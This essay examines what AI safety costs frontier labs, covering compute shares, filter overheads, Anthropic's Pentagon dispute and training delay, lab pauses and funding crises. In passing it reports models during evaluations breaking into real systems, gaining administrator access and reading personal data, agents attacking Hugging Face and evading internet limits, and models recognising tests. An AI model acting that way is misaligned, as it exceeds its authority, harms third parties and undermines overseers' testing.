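A lab whose board can legally put safety ahead of profit still needs money to do so. Safety work takes research staff, compute, testing and safeguards, and it also means turning away some business and accepting delays. Some of this spending pays for itself through sales. The safety cost is only the money, staff, compute and delay beyond what the lab's commercial interest would call for.

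Suppose a lab spends $100 million on a monitor that stops its coding model from deleting customers' files, and earns an extra $150 million because businesses trust the model more. The monitor has no safety cost, because it brings in more than the lab spent on it. The lab then spends another $100 million testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and earns an extra $10 million from customers who find the test reassuring. That test has a safety cost of $90 million.

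| Type of spending | Likely to pay for itself | Likely to be a safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff and compute | making a model follow instructions reliably | studying whether a model hides its aims from testers |
| Testing and safeguards | testing for deleted files and leaked data | filters against weapons questions that also stop harmless ones |
| Refused business | turning away a customer who would scare off others | turning away lawful, profitable work |
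| Delay | fixing a model that customers would abandon | waiting for stronger security than customers ask for |

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a safety project will also contribute to a product. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a way to train a model on people's judgements of which of two attempts was better. They were working on safety, but OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

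Anthropic has told investors it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. But it also warned in a draft prospectus that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

### Safety's share of staff and compute

The draft didn't include a figure for Anthropic's spending on safety research. The best figure comes from a separate statement in September 2026, when Anthropic said about 6% of its research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July. In the first half of the year, it spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. If 6% of that went to safety, the cost was about $360 million, or 2% of revenue.

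This estimate is rough because it rests on one week and on Anthropic's own definition of safety work. The 6% may also be a share of a smaller total than the $5.93 billion. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind regularly publishes a comparable figure, so outsiders can't rank the three labs by safety spending.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never came close to getting 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his team had at times been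 "struggling for compute".

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the safety team's share of the company's compute would have shrunk each year. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, promises 20 of them to safety and then triples its total every year. Two years later it has 900 units, and the safety team's 20 are about 2% of the total. A promise of 20% of all future compute would have given the team 180. OpenAI's promise also didn't specify how much the team should get in any one year, which made it hard to show that the company was behind.

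### Tests and filters

Safeguards use extra compute every time a customer uses the model. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that filters to block questions about weapons of mass destruction added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve a model, and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. About a year later, it reported a version that added only about 1% to compute. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, to which the older filters would have added about $560 million and the newer ones about $24 million. Research that reduces the compute a safeguard needs can therefore save a lab far more than the research costs.

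Tests of a model's abilities take less compute, but they can go badly wrong. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that four Anthropic models got into real computer systems during safety evaluations, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic said a testing partner had left the internet connection on by mistake. One model gained administrator access to an outside system, changed its settings and read someone's personal data.

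Tests are also becoming harder to trust because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic calls this a "significant limitation" on its ability to judge whether a model is safe, according to Wang and Soni. A lab can respond with longer, more realistic tests, which take more time and money.

### The Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026, Anthropic said it had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Its refusal to change its terms for the US military put much more revenue at risk.

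In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's timeline of Anthropic's year. The US government had mostly used such measures against companies tied to foreign adversaries.

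The $200 million contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The designation was far more dangerous. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, at first said that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic at all. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic depends on them for compute and much of its revenue. The formal order was narrower, and Amodei said it applied only to using Claude in work for the Pentagon. Even so, a cautious contractor might stop using Claude altogether.

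Anthropic sued in two courts in March. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, told a court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company asking a judge for urgent protection has to show that it faces serious harm, so it has reason to give a high estimate. Anthropic's accounts show no such loss. Revenue rose by about 144% in the quarter after the designation, though it might have risen faster without the dispute. The publicity brought in some customers, and Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps within days of the refusal.

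On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April, however, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. Anthropic could work with other agencies but was still shut out of Pentagon contracts. Neither ruling settled whether the designations were lawful.

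OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, though critics doubted that the wording was as strict as Anthropic's terms. A competitor therefore gained the customer that Anthropic lost by refusing.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced its most widely reported delay on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the industry had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) than it could then provide. So it moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay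 of at least six weeks.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision to delay training Anthropic's latest AI model, and that the company had made it "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They came mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the team that runs finished models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic had fixed more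 than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

The third measure was a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for alignment, security and safety research, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

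### What the delay might cost

If 150 people transferred in all, their pay at the third-quarter average would be about $190 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on compute in two days. Anthropic would have paid them anyway, so the transfers don't add to its payroll, but they do take those people away from work on new models.

The delay to the next model could cost much more. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. Suppose it had been going to keep growing at that rate, and the delay moved the whole revenue curve back by six weeks. A quarter has 13 weeks, so revenue at any later date would be lower by

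1 − 1.47^(−6/13) ≈ 0.16

or about 16%. In a quarter when Anthropic would have taken in $25 billion, it would lose about $4 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates and delays.

| Revenue growth per quarter | 3 days' delay | 6 weeks' delay | 12 weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 10% | 19% |
| 47% | 1.3% | 16% | 30% |

Revenue can't grow by 47% a quarter for long, so the total loss depends on where revenue levels off. If Anthropic's run rate doubled from its October level of $81 billion and then stopped growing, a six-week delay in that growth would cost the company six weeks of the additional $81 billion a year, or about $9.3 billion. Most of that would be lost profit, because much of Anthropic's compute bill is fixed.

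The real loss is almost certainly smaller. The calculation assumes that growth stops completely for six weeks, but customers can keep finding new uses for the models Anthropic already sells. Anthropic can also keep improving those models, because smaller experiments and later stages of training continue. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, when the next pretraining run would otherwise have been starting or about to start.

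The postponed run also frees compute. Anthropic was short of compute and renting more at high prices, so it could give the freed chips to paying customers or other research, and the delay might even have raised its short-term profit. If it had instead left a tenth of its compute idle for six weeks, it would have wasted about $455 million at the third-quarter rate.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model in an earlier and longer delay, from February to June 2026, and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. This is only one case, and an earlier release might have brought in even more, but it suggests that a lab's revenue can keep growing while its best model is held back, and may depend little on any single model.

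The 16% could be too low only if the delay drove customers away for good. Amodei says US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase nearly half of a three-month lead, and a lab with a one-month lead would fall behind. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

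A legal waiting period for every US lab would remove much of this danger, because no lab could take another's customers by skipping it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese labs, which it estimates are six to seven months behind, wouldn't necessarily gain the revenue US labs lost.

### How much time the delay buys

The reasons the delay costs Anthropic little also limit its safety benefit. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic's commercial progress also slipped by three days, revenue would be about 1% lower than it would have been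 otherwise.

The 14-day wait is the less publicised measure, but by the same model it may cause more delay. Keeping it up throughout a period of rapid AI progress would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. If four models a year counted as advancing the frontier, Anthropic's researchers would have to work with an older model for up to eight weeks of the year. These forecasts are very uncertain.

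Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes six more generations of models before AI escapes human control, and calculates that the waits would total 84 days.

Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the delay. They never saw the original schedule, and a lab that had just finished one pretraining run might not have been ready to begin another. A commenter raised this possibility on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The best evidence that Anthropic moved the date is its October prospectus, where the company said it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month, because a false statement there could expose it to lawsuits.

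The prospectus gave a more commercial reason than the essay did. In it, Anthropic said it wanted to prevent the theft of its intellectual property, including its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With stolen weights, criminals could run Claude without safeguards, but competitors could also copy a product that cost billions of dollars. Shareholders might have wanted some of this security work even if they cared nothing about safety, so safety accounts for only part of the six weeks.

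Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also thought Anthropic played down in its prospectus how much it was willing to give up for safety. A company has reason to play this down when selling shares and to emphasize it when its chief executive is addressing critics.

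### The share price on the day

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and closed up 15.9% at $106.45. With roughly 13 billion shares, the day's gain was worth about $190 billion. One day's price isn't enough to conclude that investors reward caution.

Investors had other news to react to. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, though Nolan reports that the company hadn't confirmed them and that some experts thought the claims overblown. Such a breakthrough would make Anthropic's technology look more powerful, which could raise the share price even if investors disliked the delay. MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, which forced index funds to buy.

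The October prospectus had already disclosed that Anthropic postponed a pretraining run by more than a month. The essay added the transfers and the 14-day wait.

Even without other news, the cost of the delay would be hard to see in the share price. A loss of $9.3 billion is less than 1% of what Anthropic was worth that morning, and the shares had already moved by far more than that since the listing. Investors could have taken the whole loss into account and still bid the shares up for another reason. Share price changes after many delays at several labs would be better evidence, once adjusted for each day's other news and for movements in technology shares.

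### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had stopped more of its work than Anthropic earlier in the year, mostly after its own agents got out of control. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

| Lab | Made public in 2026 | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
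|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | two weeks | its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
| Anthropic | 31 August | some training of unreleased models | several weeks | unauthorised actions by its models |
| OpenAI | late September | training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | until it had better safeguards | an agent got round limits on its internet access |
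| OpenAI | 28 September | public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | no new date | the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| Anthropic | 30 November | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks | a higher standard of security and alignment |

OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India cited OpenAI's account of the agent that got round its internet limits. The Wall Street Journal reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed it.

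Shelving a finished model probably costs more than postponing a training run of similar importance. OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra, and it can't recover that money while the model stays off the market. If rivals' releases make a model obsolete after six months, holding it back for six weeks cuts its time on the market by almost a quarter. A lab that postpones pretraining hasn't yet paid for the run and can use the compute for other work in the meantime.

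A long wait would also be harder for OpenAI to fund than for Anthropic. OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 is about $45 billion, or around $5 billion every six weeks, whereas Anthropic's operations were bringing in cash.

Not all of the cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a safety cost, though. Few businesses would want a model that goes beyond its instructions, so OpenAI might have shelved this one for commercial reasons alone.

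## What labs have done when money ran short

A lab that delays or shelves a model needs enough cash to get through the wait. If it runs short, it can cut costs, take money it once refused, change its business or its legal form, sell its team, or close. Labs have done all of these except close, though Character.AI has come near that.

Some of these labs couldn't pay their bills. Others had plenty of cash for their current work but too little for the models they wanted to train next. Leaders in both groups usually described their situation as one of necessity, but the second group could have chosen to do less.

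### Cutting costs at Stability AI

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, ran out of money. It raised $101 million in October 2022 at a valuation of $1 billion. According to internal figures that Forbes obtained, it expected to spend $99 million on compute in 2023 and $54 million on staff and other running costs, against revenue of $11 million. The 2022 round would have covered that shortfall for less than nine months. By the summer of 2023, the company was behind on its payments to Amazon.

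Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and the company then cut about a tenth of its staff. The layoffs could not have ended its losses, because it would have lost $88 million a year even with no staff or other running costs.

New investors, including Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, put about $80 million into Stability in June 2024. Press reports say suppliers also forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from roughly $300 million of future bills, so the suppliers did more to rescue it than the investors did. In 2023 Stability could have bought less compute or charged for models it gave away, but a year later it had few choices left.

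Anthropic's suppliers would find it much harder to be as generous as Stability's were. Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion, more than 2,000 times what Stability's suppliers gave up. Few suppliers could forgive even a tenth of those commitments without getting into financial trouble themselves.

### Anthropic and Gulf money

In July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message, which WIRED obtained, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that the investment would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as calling "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a "pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The American Bazaar notes that Anthropic had earlier refused Saudi money.

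Amodei wanted Gulf investment mainly because the funds were so large. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reports that he put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. WIRED reported that he also blamed the other labs. He would have preferred that none of them court the Gulf states, but since they were, he thought a company that held out alone would be at a disadvantage. He still opposed building the largest data centres there, and wanted investment that gave the funds no control.

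Amodei admitted that the hope of further investment could also give the funds some influence. He proposed taking whatever money Anthropic could get without conditions and refusing any conditions that came later.

Critics called the decision a plain reversal, because Amodei had written that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, and now his company would make autocratic governments richer. A fund that invested $500 million in September 2025 would have held shares worth a little over $2 billion at the listing price, after dilution from later share issues. Critics can also point out that "our rivals do it" would justify almost any compromise, and that a company that has taken the money once will find it harder to refuse next time.

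Defenders of Gulf investment answer that a small shareholding gives a government a share of the profits but no say over Claude. OpenAI had gone further by planning a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi. Defenders also argue that if Anthropic fell behind for lack of money, the Gulf funds would invest in its competitors anyway, and a more cautious lab would have lost influence. Amodei openly told his staff about the drawbacks, which made it easier for them to object.

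Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in September 2025 and again in February 2026. MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI fund that has also backed OpenAI and xAI, helped lead the February round. Abu Dhabi already had a stake through shares that one of its state funds had bought from FTX's estate.

A cash shortage did not force Anthropic to take Gulf money. Its operations burned about $2 billion in the first nine months of 2025, so the $3.5 billion it had raised that March would alone have lasted over a year. In September it received offers of $25 billion and accepted $13 billion. Unless Gulf investors made up almost half of those offers, it could have filled the round without them. Amodei couldn't be sure of that in July, and the rounds of 2026 were far larger. But the argument for taking the money depends on Anthropic needing it to stay at the frontier, and the September offers suggest it could have stayed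 there for some time without Qatar.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in early 2026 to bring in more money, though Altman had called advertising a "last resort" at Harvard in May 2024. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in protest. She argued in the New York Times that people had told ChatGPT their medical fears and private troubles, and that ads would give the company a reason to exploit them. OpenAI said that advertisers wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers or see users' conversations.

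OpenAI's need for money is easier to document than Anthropic's, because OpenAI expected to burn about $45 billion in 2026. It could instead have limited free use or raised prices, at the risk of losing users to Google. Altman's remark wasn't a promise, but OpenAI did give up a business in which it earned nothing extra by keeping people talking.

### OpenAI's passage from charity to capped-profit company

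OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity with $1 billion of announced pledges. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't, according to emails published in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). The charity received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, for a total of about $135 million, or 14% of what it had announced.

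At first this was enough. OpenAI reported spending $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses. But that year its researchers were training a system to play the video game Dota 2, which needed far more compute than they had expected. In June Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, explained the problem in an email to Musk, which OpenAI later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). He wrote that researchers had learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, so the minimum cluster a lab needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times.

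A month later Sutskever asked to expand from 600 chips to 5,000. He also estimated the hardware needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledges announced in 2015 | $1 billion |
| Donations received | about $135 million |
| Cost of 5,000 chips for a year (2017 estimate) | at most $17–18 million |
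| Hardware to build AGI (2017 estimate) | less than $10 billion |
| What Musk thought OpenAI needed (December 2018) | billions a year |
| Microsoft's first investment (July 2019) | $1 billion |

The charity could afford the 5,000 chips. It couldn't afford Sutskever's $10 billion, which was more than 70 times all the donations it received.

In 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI should become a for-profit company, but they disagreed about who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that this could give one person absolute control over AGI. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn,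 then covered the salaries and running costs that Musk would no longer pay.

Musk, a donor, had caused the shortage by using his money as leverage. He then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, which would have given the lab a $1 billion budget right away. The researchers didn't want to work at Tesla, and Sutskever and Brockman had already objected that it owed its shareholders the highest possible return. OpenAI also considered selling a new cryptocurrency, which Musk thought would destroy its credibility. Musk left OpenAI in February 2018.

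By December 2018 the cash shortage was over. Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years "even with aggressive growth". Musk answered that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough to matter against Google. Three months later, while it could still pay its staff, OpenAI changed its legal form so that it could compete with Google.

Money had also influenced the founders more personally. In the September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions and had given up too much control because of it. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself in court, so this admission by its own founders is more convincing than the passages that make Musk look bad.

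In March 2019 the charity set up OpenAI LP, a partnership that could sell stakes to investors and staff. The charity's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of the directors could own a stake, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. According to an October 2022 message that OpenAI published, the board could cancel all the equity "if needed for safety".

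First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the charity would get the rest. If a $10 million investment grew to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would get $2 billion. OpenAI said later investors would have lower caps. Very few start-ups return 100 times an investor's money, so the cap would cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. The cap was meant for that outcome, but OpenAI agreed to drop it once the outcome began to look likely.

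Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more than seven times the donations, and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The charity kept legal control but came to depend on one supplier, and that dependence mattered much when its board dismissed Altman in 2023.

OpenAI could have remained a charity. Brockman reported in January 2018 that people were willing to donate, though many more wanted to invest. As a charity, OpenAI would probably have ended up like the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that still does respected research and publishes its models but doesn't compete with the largest labs. Whether that would have been worse for safety depends on how much a safety-focused lab gains by working at the frontier.

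### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming it had broken its promise to remain a charity. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes his complaint that OpenAI and Microsoft were "exploiting Musk's donations" to build a monopoly. He later published extracts from Brockman's private journal. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* that he had taken the extracts out of context and had himself agreed to a for-profit structure.

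Musk sought Altman's removal and up to $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026); other reports put the sum at $150 billion. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment.

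So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal, and asked for a separate final judgment on these claims so he could appeal while the rest of the case continued. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a review of the case written after 10 August, the judge hadn't granted the separate judgment and Musk hadn't yet appealed.

The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI say OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding them. Judge Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce. OpenAI has countersued. In July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to look for a settlement, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports.

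A donor who thinks a lab has abandoned its charitable purpose may have only a few years to sue. OpenAI changed in steps over a decade, and Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. By the time such a change is obvious, the deadline for challenging its most important steps may have passed.

### Selling the team

A larger company can take over a small lab without buying it, by hiring its leaders and many of its researchers and licensing its technology. The lab uses the licence fee to compensate its investors and continues with the remaining staff. The payment amounts below come from press reports.

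| Lab | Hired by | Payment | Money raised before | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | about $1.5 billion | a company selling to businesses |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | about $330 million | about $415 million | a small company building AI agents |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | about $2.7 billion | about $190 million | the chatbot service and most of the staff |

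Inflection was the closest of these to a safety-focused lab. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan, and made it a public benefit corporation. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft. Its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users but earned very little. Nine months after the fundraising, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid $620 million for a licence to use Inflection's models, which Inflection could also keep using, and about $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring.

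It isn't clear that Inflection was about to run out of money. Investors reportedly got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they put in. On $1.5 billion invested, that would be far more than Microsoft paid, so either Inflection still had a lot of unspent cash or some investors received only part of their return. Its real problem was that it couldn't see how to pay for the next models. It could have kept Pi running with a smaller team, or sold to businesses from the start, as it did afterwards.

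Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation did little to protect it. Its employees were free to resign, so Microsoft could hire them without buying Inflection's shares or changing its charter. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust couldn't stop researchers from leaving either. It could only act through the board to refuse to license Anthropic's models to their new employer.

Labs have also changed hands since 2024. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, for $250 billion in shares. xAI had reportedly spent $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025, and the sale gave it the support of a company with a profitable satellite business. It wasn't a rescue from bankruptcy, because xAI had raised another $20 billion in January 2026.

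### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The company behind Character.AI, which lets people chat with fictional characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It told the court that high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and dealings with regulators had left it unable to generate enough cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It had more than 200 creditors and other parties to notify.

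In 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and licensed the company's technology. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (Katz McKim, 2026) describes the deal as an unusual way of acquiring the company. Most of Google's money went to shareholders. Character.AI still had to pay to serve its millions of users, and it faced lawsuits claiming that its chatbots had contributed to suicides and self-harm among teenagers. It settled five cases in 2026 and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations.

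Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for some of Character.AI's intellectual property, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). That is less than 1% of what Google paid, although Google was paying mainly for researchers. Character.AI plans to complete a court-supervised sale by the end of the year, and may close the service if it can't.

Character.ai's court papers document its shortage of money. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, is right that the company was still burning cash after making its product worse. He draws a much wider conclusion about the AI industry, but few AI companies have so many young users, so many lawsuits and so little to sell to businesses. In the same year, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run its models for customers.

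Character.AI's 2024 arrangement with Google was better for its shareholders and founders than for people with claims against the company, although some families sued Google too. If Character.AI had sold the whole company instead, the buyer would have taken on its lawsuits as well as its researchers, and the price might have been lower.

### What happens to model weights

Model weights are files that can be copied for almost nothing. After a licence like Microsoft's, both companies have the model, and each decides how to protect and use it. Once a lab has published its weights, no later owner can withdraw them, so Stability's new investors couldn't take back Stable Diffusion. Several of the researchers who had created it left and started Black Forest Labs, which released a competing model in August 2024.

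A frontier lab that keeps its weights secret needs expensive security staff to protect them, because the weights may be both its most valuable asset and its most dangerous one. If the lab can't pay those staff, the weights may still be on its servers. Deleting them could be the safest course if no careful buyer appears, but creditors would probably ask the court to prevent it because they could otherwise sell the weights.

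In November 2025, Anthropic promised that for at least as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released. The promise does not cover what would happen to the weights if the company failed.

### What happens to safety staff and promises

When a company hires a lab's team, it chooses whom to take. It may already have safety staff and rules for releasing models, so a safety researcher may be less useful to it than someone who knows how to train models. There is little public information about what happened to the safety staff of Inflection, Adept or Character.AI.

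DeepMind is the best-known example of safety work that survived a sale. Google bought the London lab in 2014 for a reported £400 million, which gave it far more compute than it could have afforded alone. Its safety research continued and grew, but the promises its founders had obtained were less durable. Google agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named, and reportedly agreed that the military wouldn't use DeepMind's technology. The founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. In February 2025, Google also dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons from its published principles.

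Whether a lab's promises bind a buyer depends largely on how the lab made them and how the buyer acquires the lab. In a merger, the buyer normally takes on the lab's contracts. A buyer of selected assets takes on only the obligations it agrees to, and a company that only hires the staff takes on none. Few people could enforce a blog post or a voluntary safety policy against the lab itself, let alone against a buyer. Inflection had signed the voluntary safety commitments that the White House negotiated in July 2023. Microsoft, which hired Inflection's researchers, had signed them too, but nothing required the researchers' new employer to have the same commitments.

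A lab can weaken its promises without being sold. xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation by May 2024, and the public learned of it more than a year later. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development at a time when it was not short of money.

### Why quiet sales have been more common than bankruptcy

A lab's researchers can leave in days, well before a months-long bankruptcy is over. Suppose a lab owes $300 million and has 100 researchers, and a larger company would pay $5 million for each of them. If 60 of them leave during the bankruptcy, the company would pay $200 million instead of $500 million, which is too little to cover the debt.

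| | Sale price | Creditors receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet sale now | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| Sale in bankruptcy | $200 million | $200 million | nothing |

The quiet sale leaves both creditors and shareholders better off than bankruptcy would, and the researchers keep their jobs. The founders can describe it as a partnership, and customers have less reason to leave than if their supplier were in court. Few of the young labs had creditors who could force a bankruptcy anyway, because they had raised most of their money by selling shares. This assumes that the lab pays its debts from the proceeds. If it passes the money to shareholders and keeps the debts, it may still go bankrupt later.

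The buyers had their own reasons to avoid a full purchase, since hiring people and licensing technology can be quicker than a merger and may attract less attention from competition authorities. The second advantage has shrunk because Britain's competition regulator decided in September 2024 that it could review Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a merger, although it then cleared the deal.

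Quiet sales are also easy to mistake for successes. A lab that files for bankruptcy has to explain its finances to a court, but one that sells its team before it runs out of cash never has to publish its accounts, so the public record may leave out some shortages.

Anthropic would be much harder to sell quietly. A buyer of the whole company would take on its $900.9 billion of purchase commitments, and the companies most able to afford it are its suppliers and competitors, whose bids regulators would examine closely. A rival could still try to hire its researchers without taking on its contracts, as Microsoft offered to do with OpenAI's staff in 2023. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for the compute but have far fewer people to use it.

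## Whether a safety-focused lab must compete at the frontier

A lab that studied AI safety without building frontier models would need far less money, and it would never have to sign a compute contract large enough to bankrupt it. Anthropic's founders chose to build them anyway. Their case rests on five premises:

1. Other companies will build advanced AI whether or not the lab does.
2. Useful safety research, and influence over other labs, require frontier models.
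3. Frontier models require commercial revenue.
4. The lab will stay more careful than the companies it displaces.
5. Its entry does not speed up the race by more than its care is worth.

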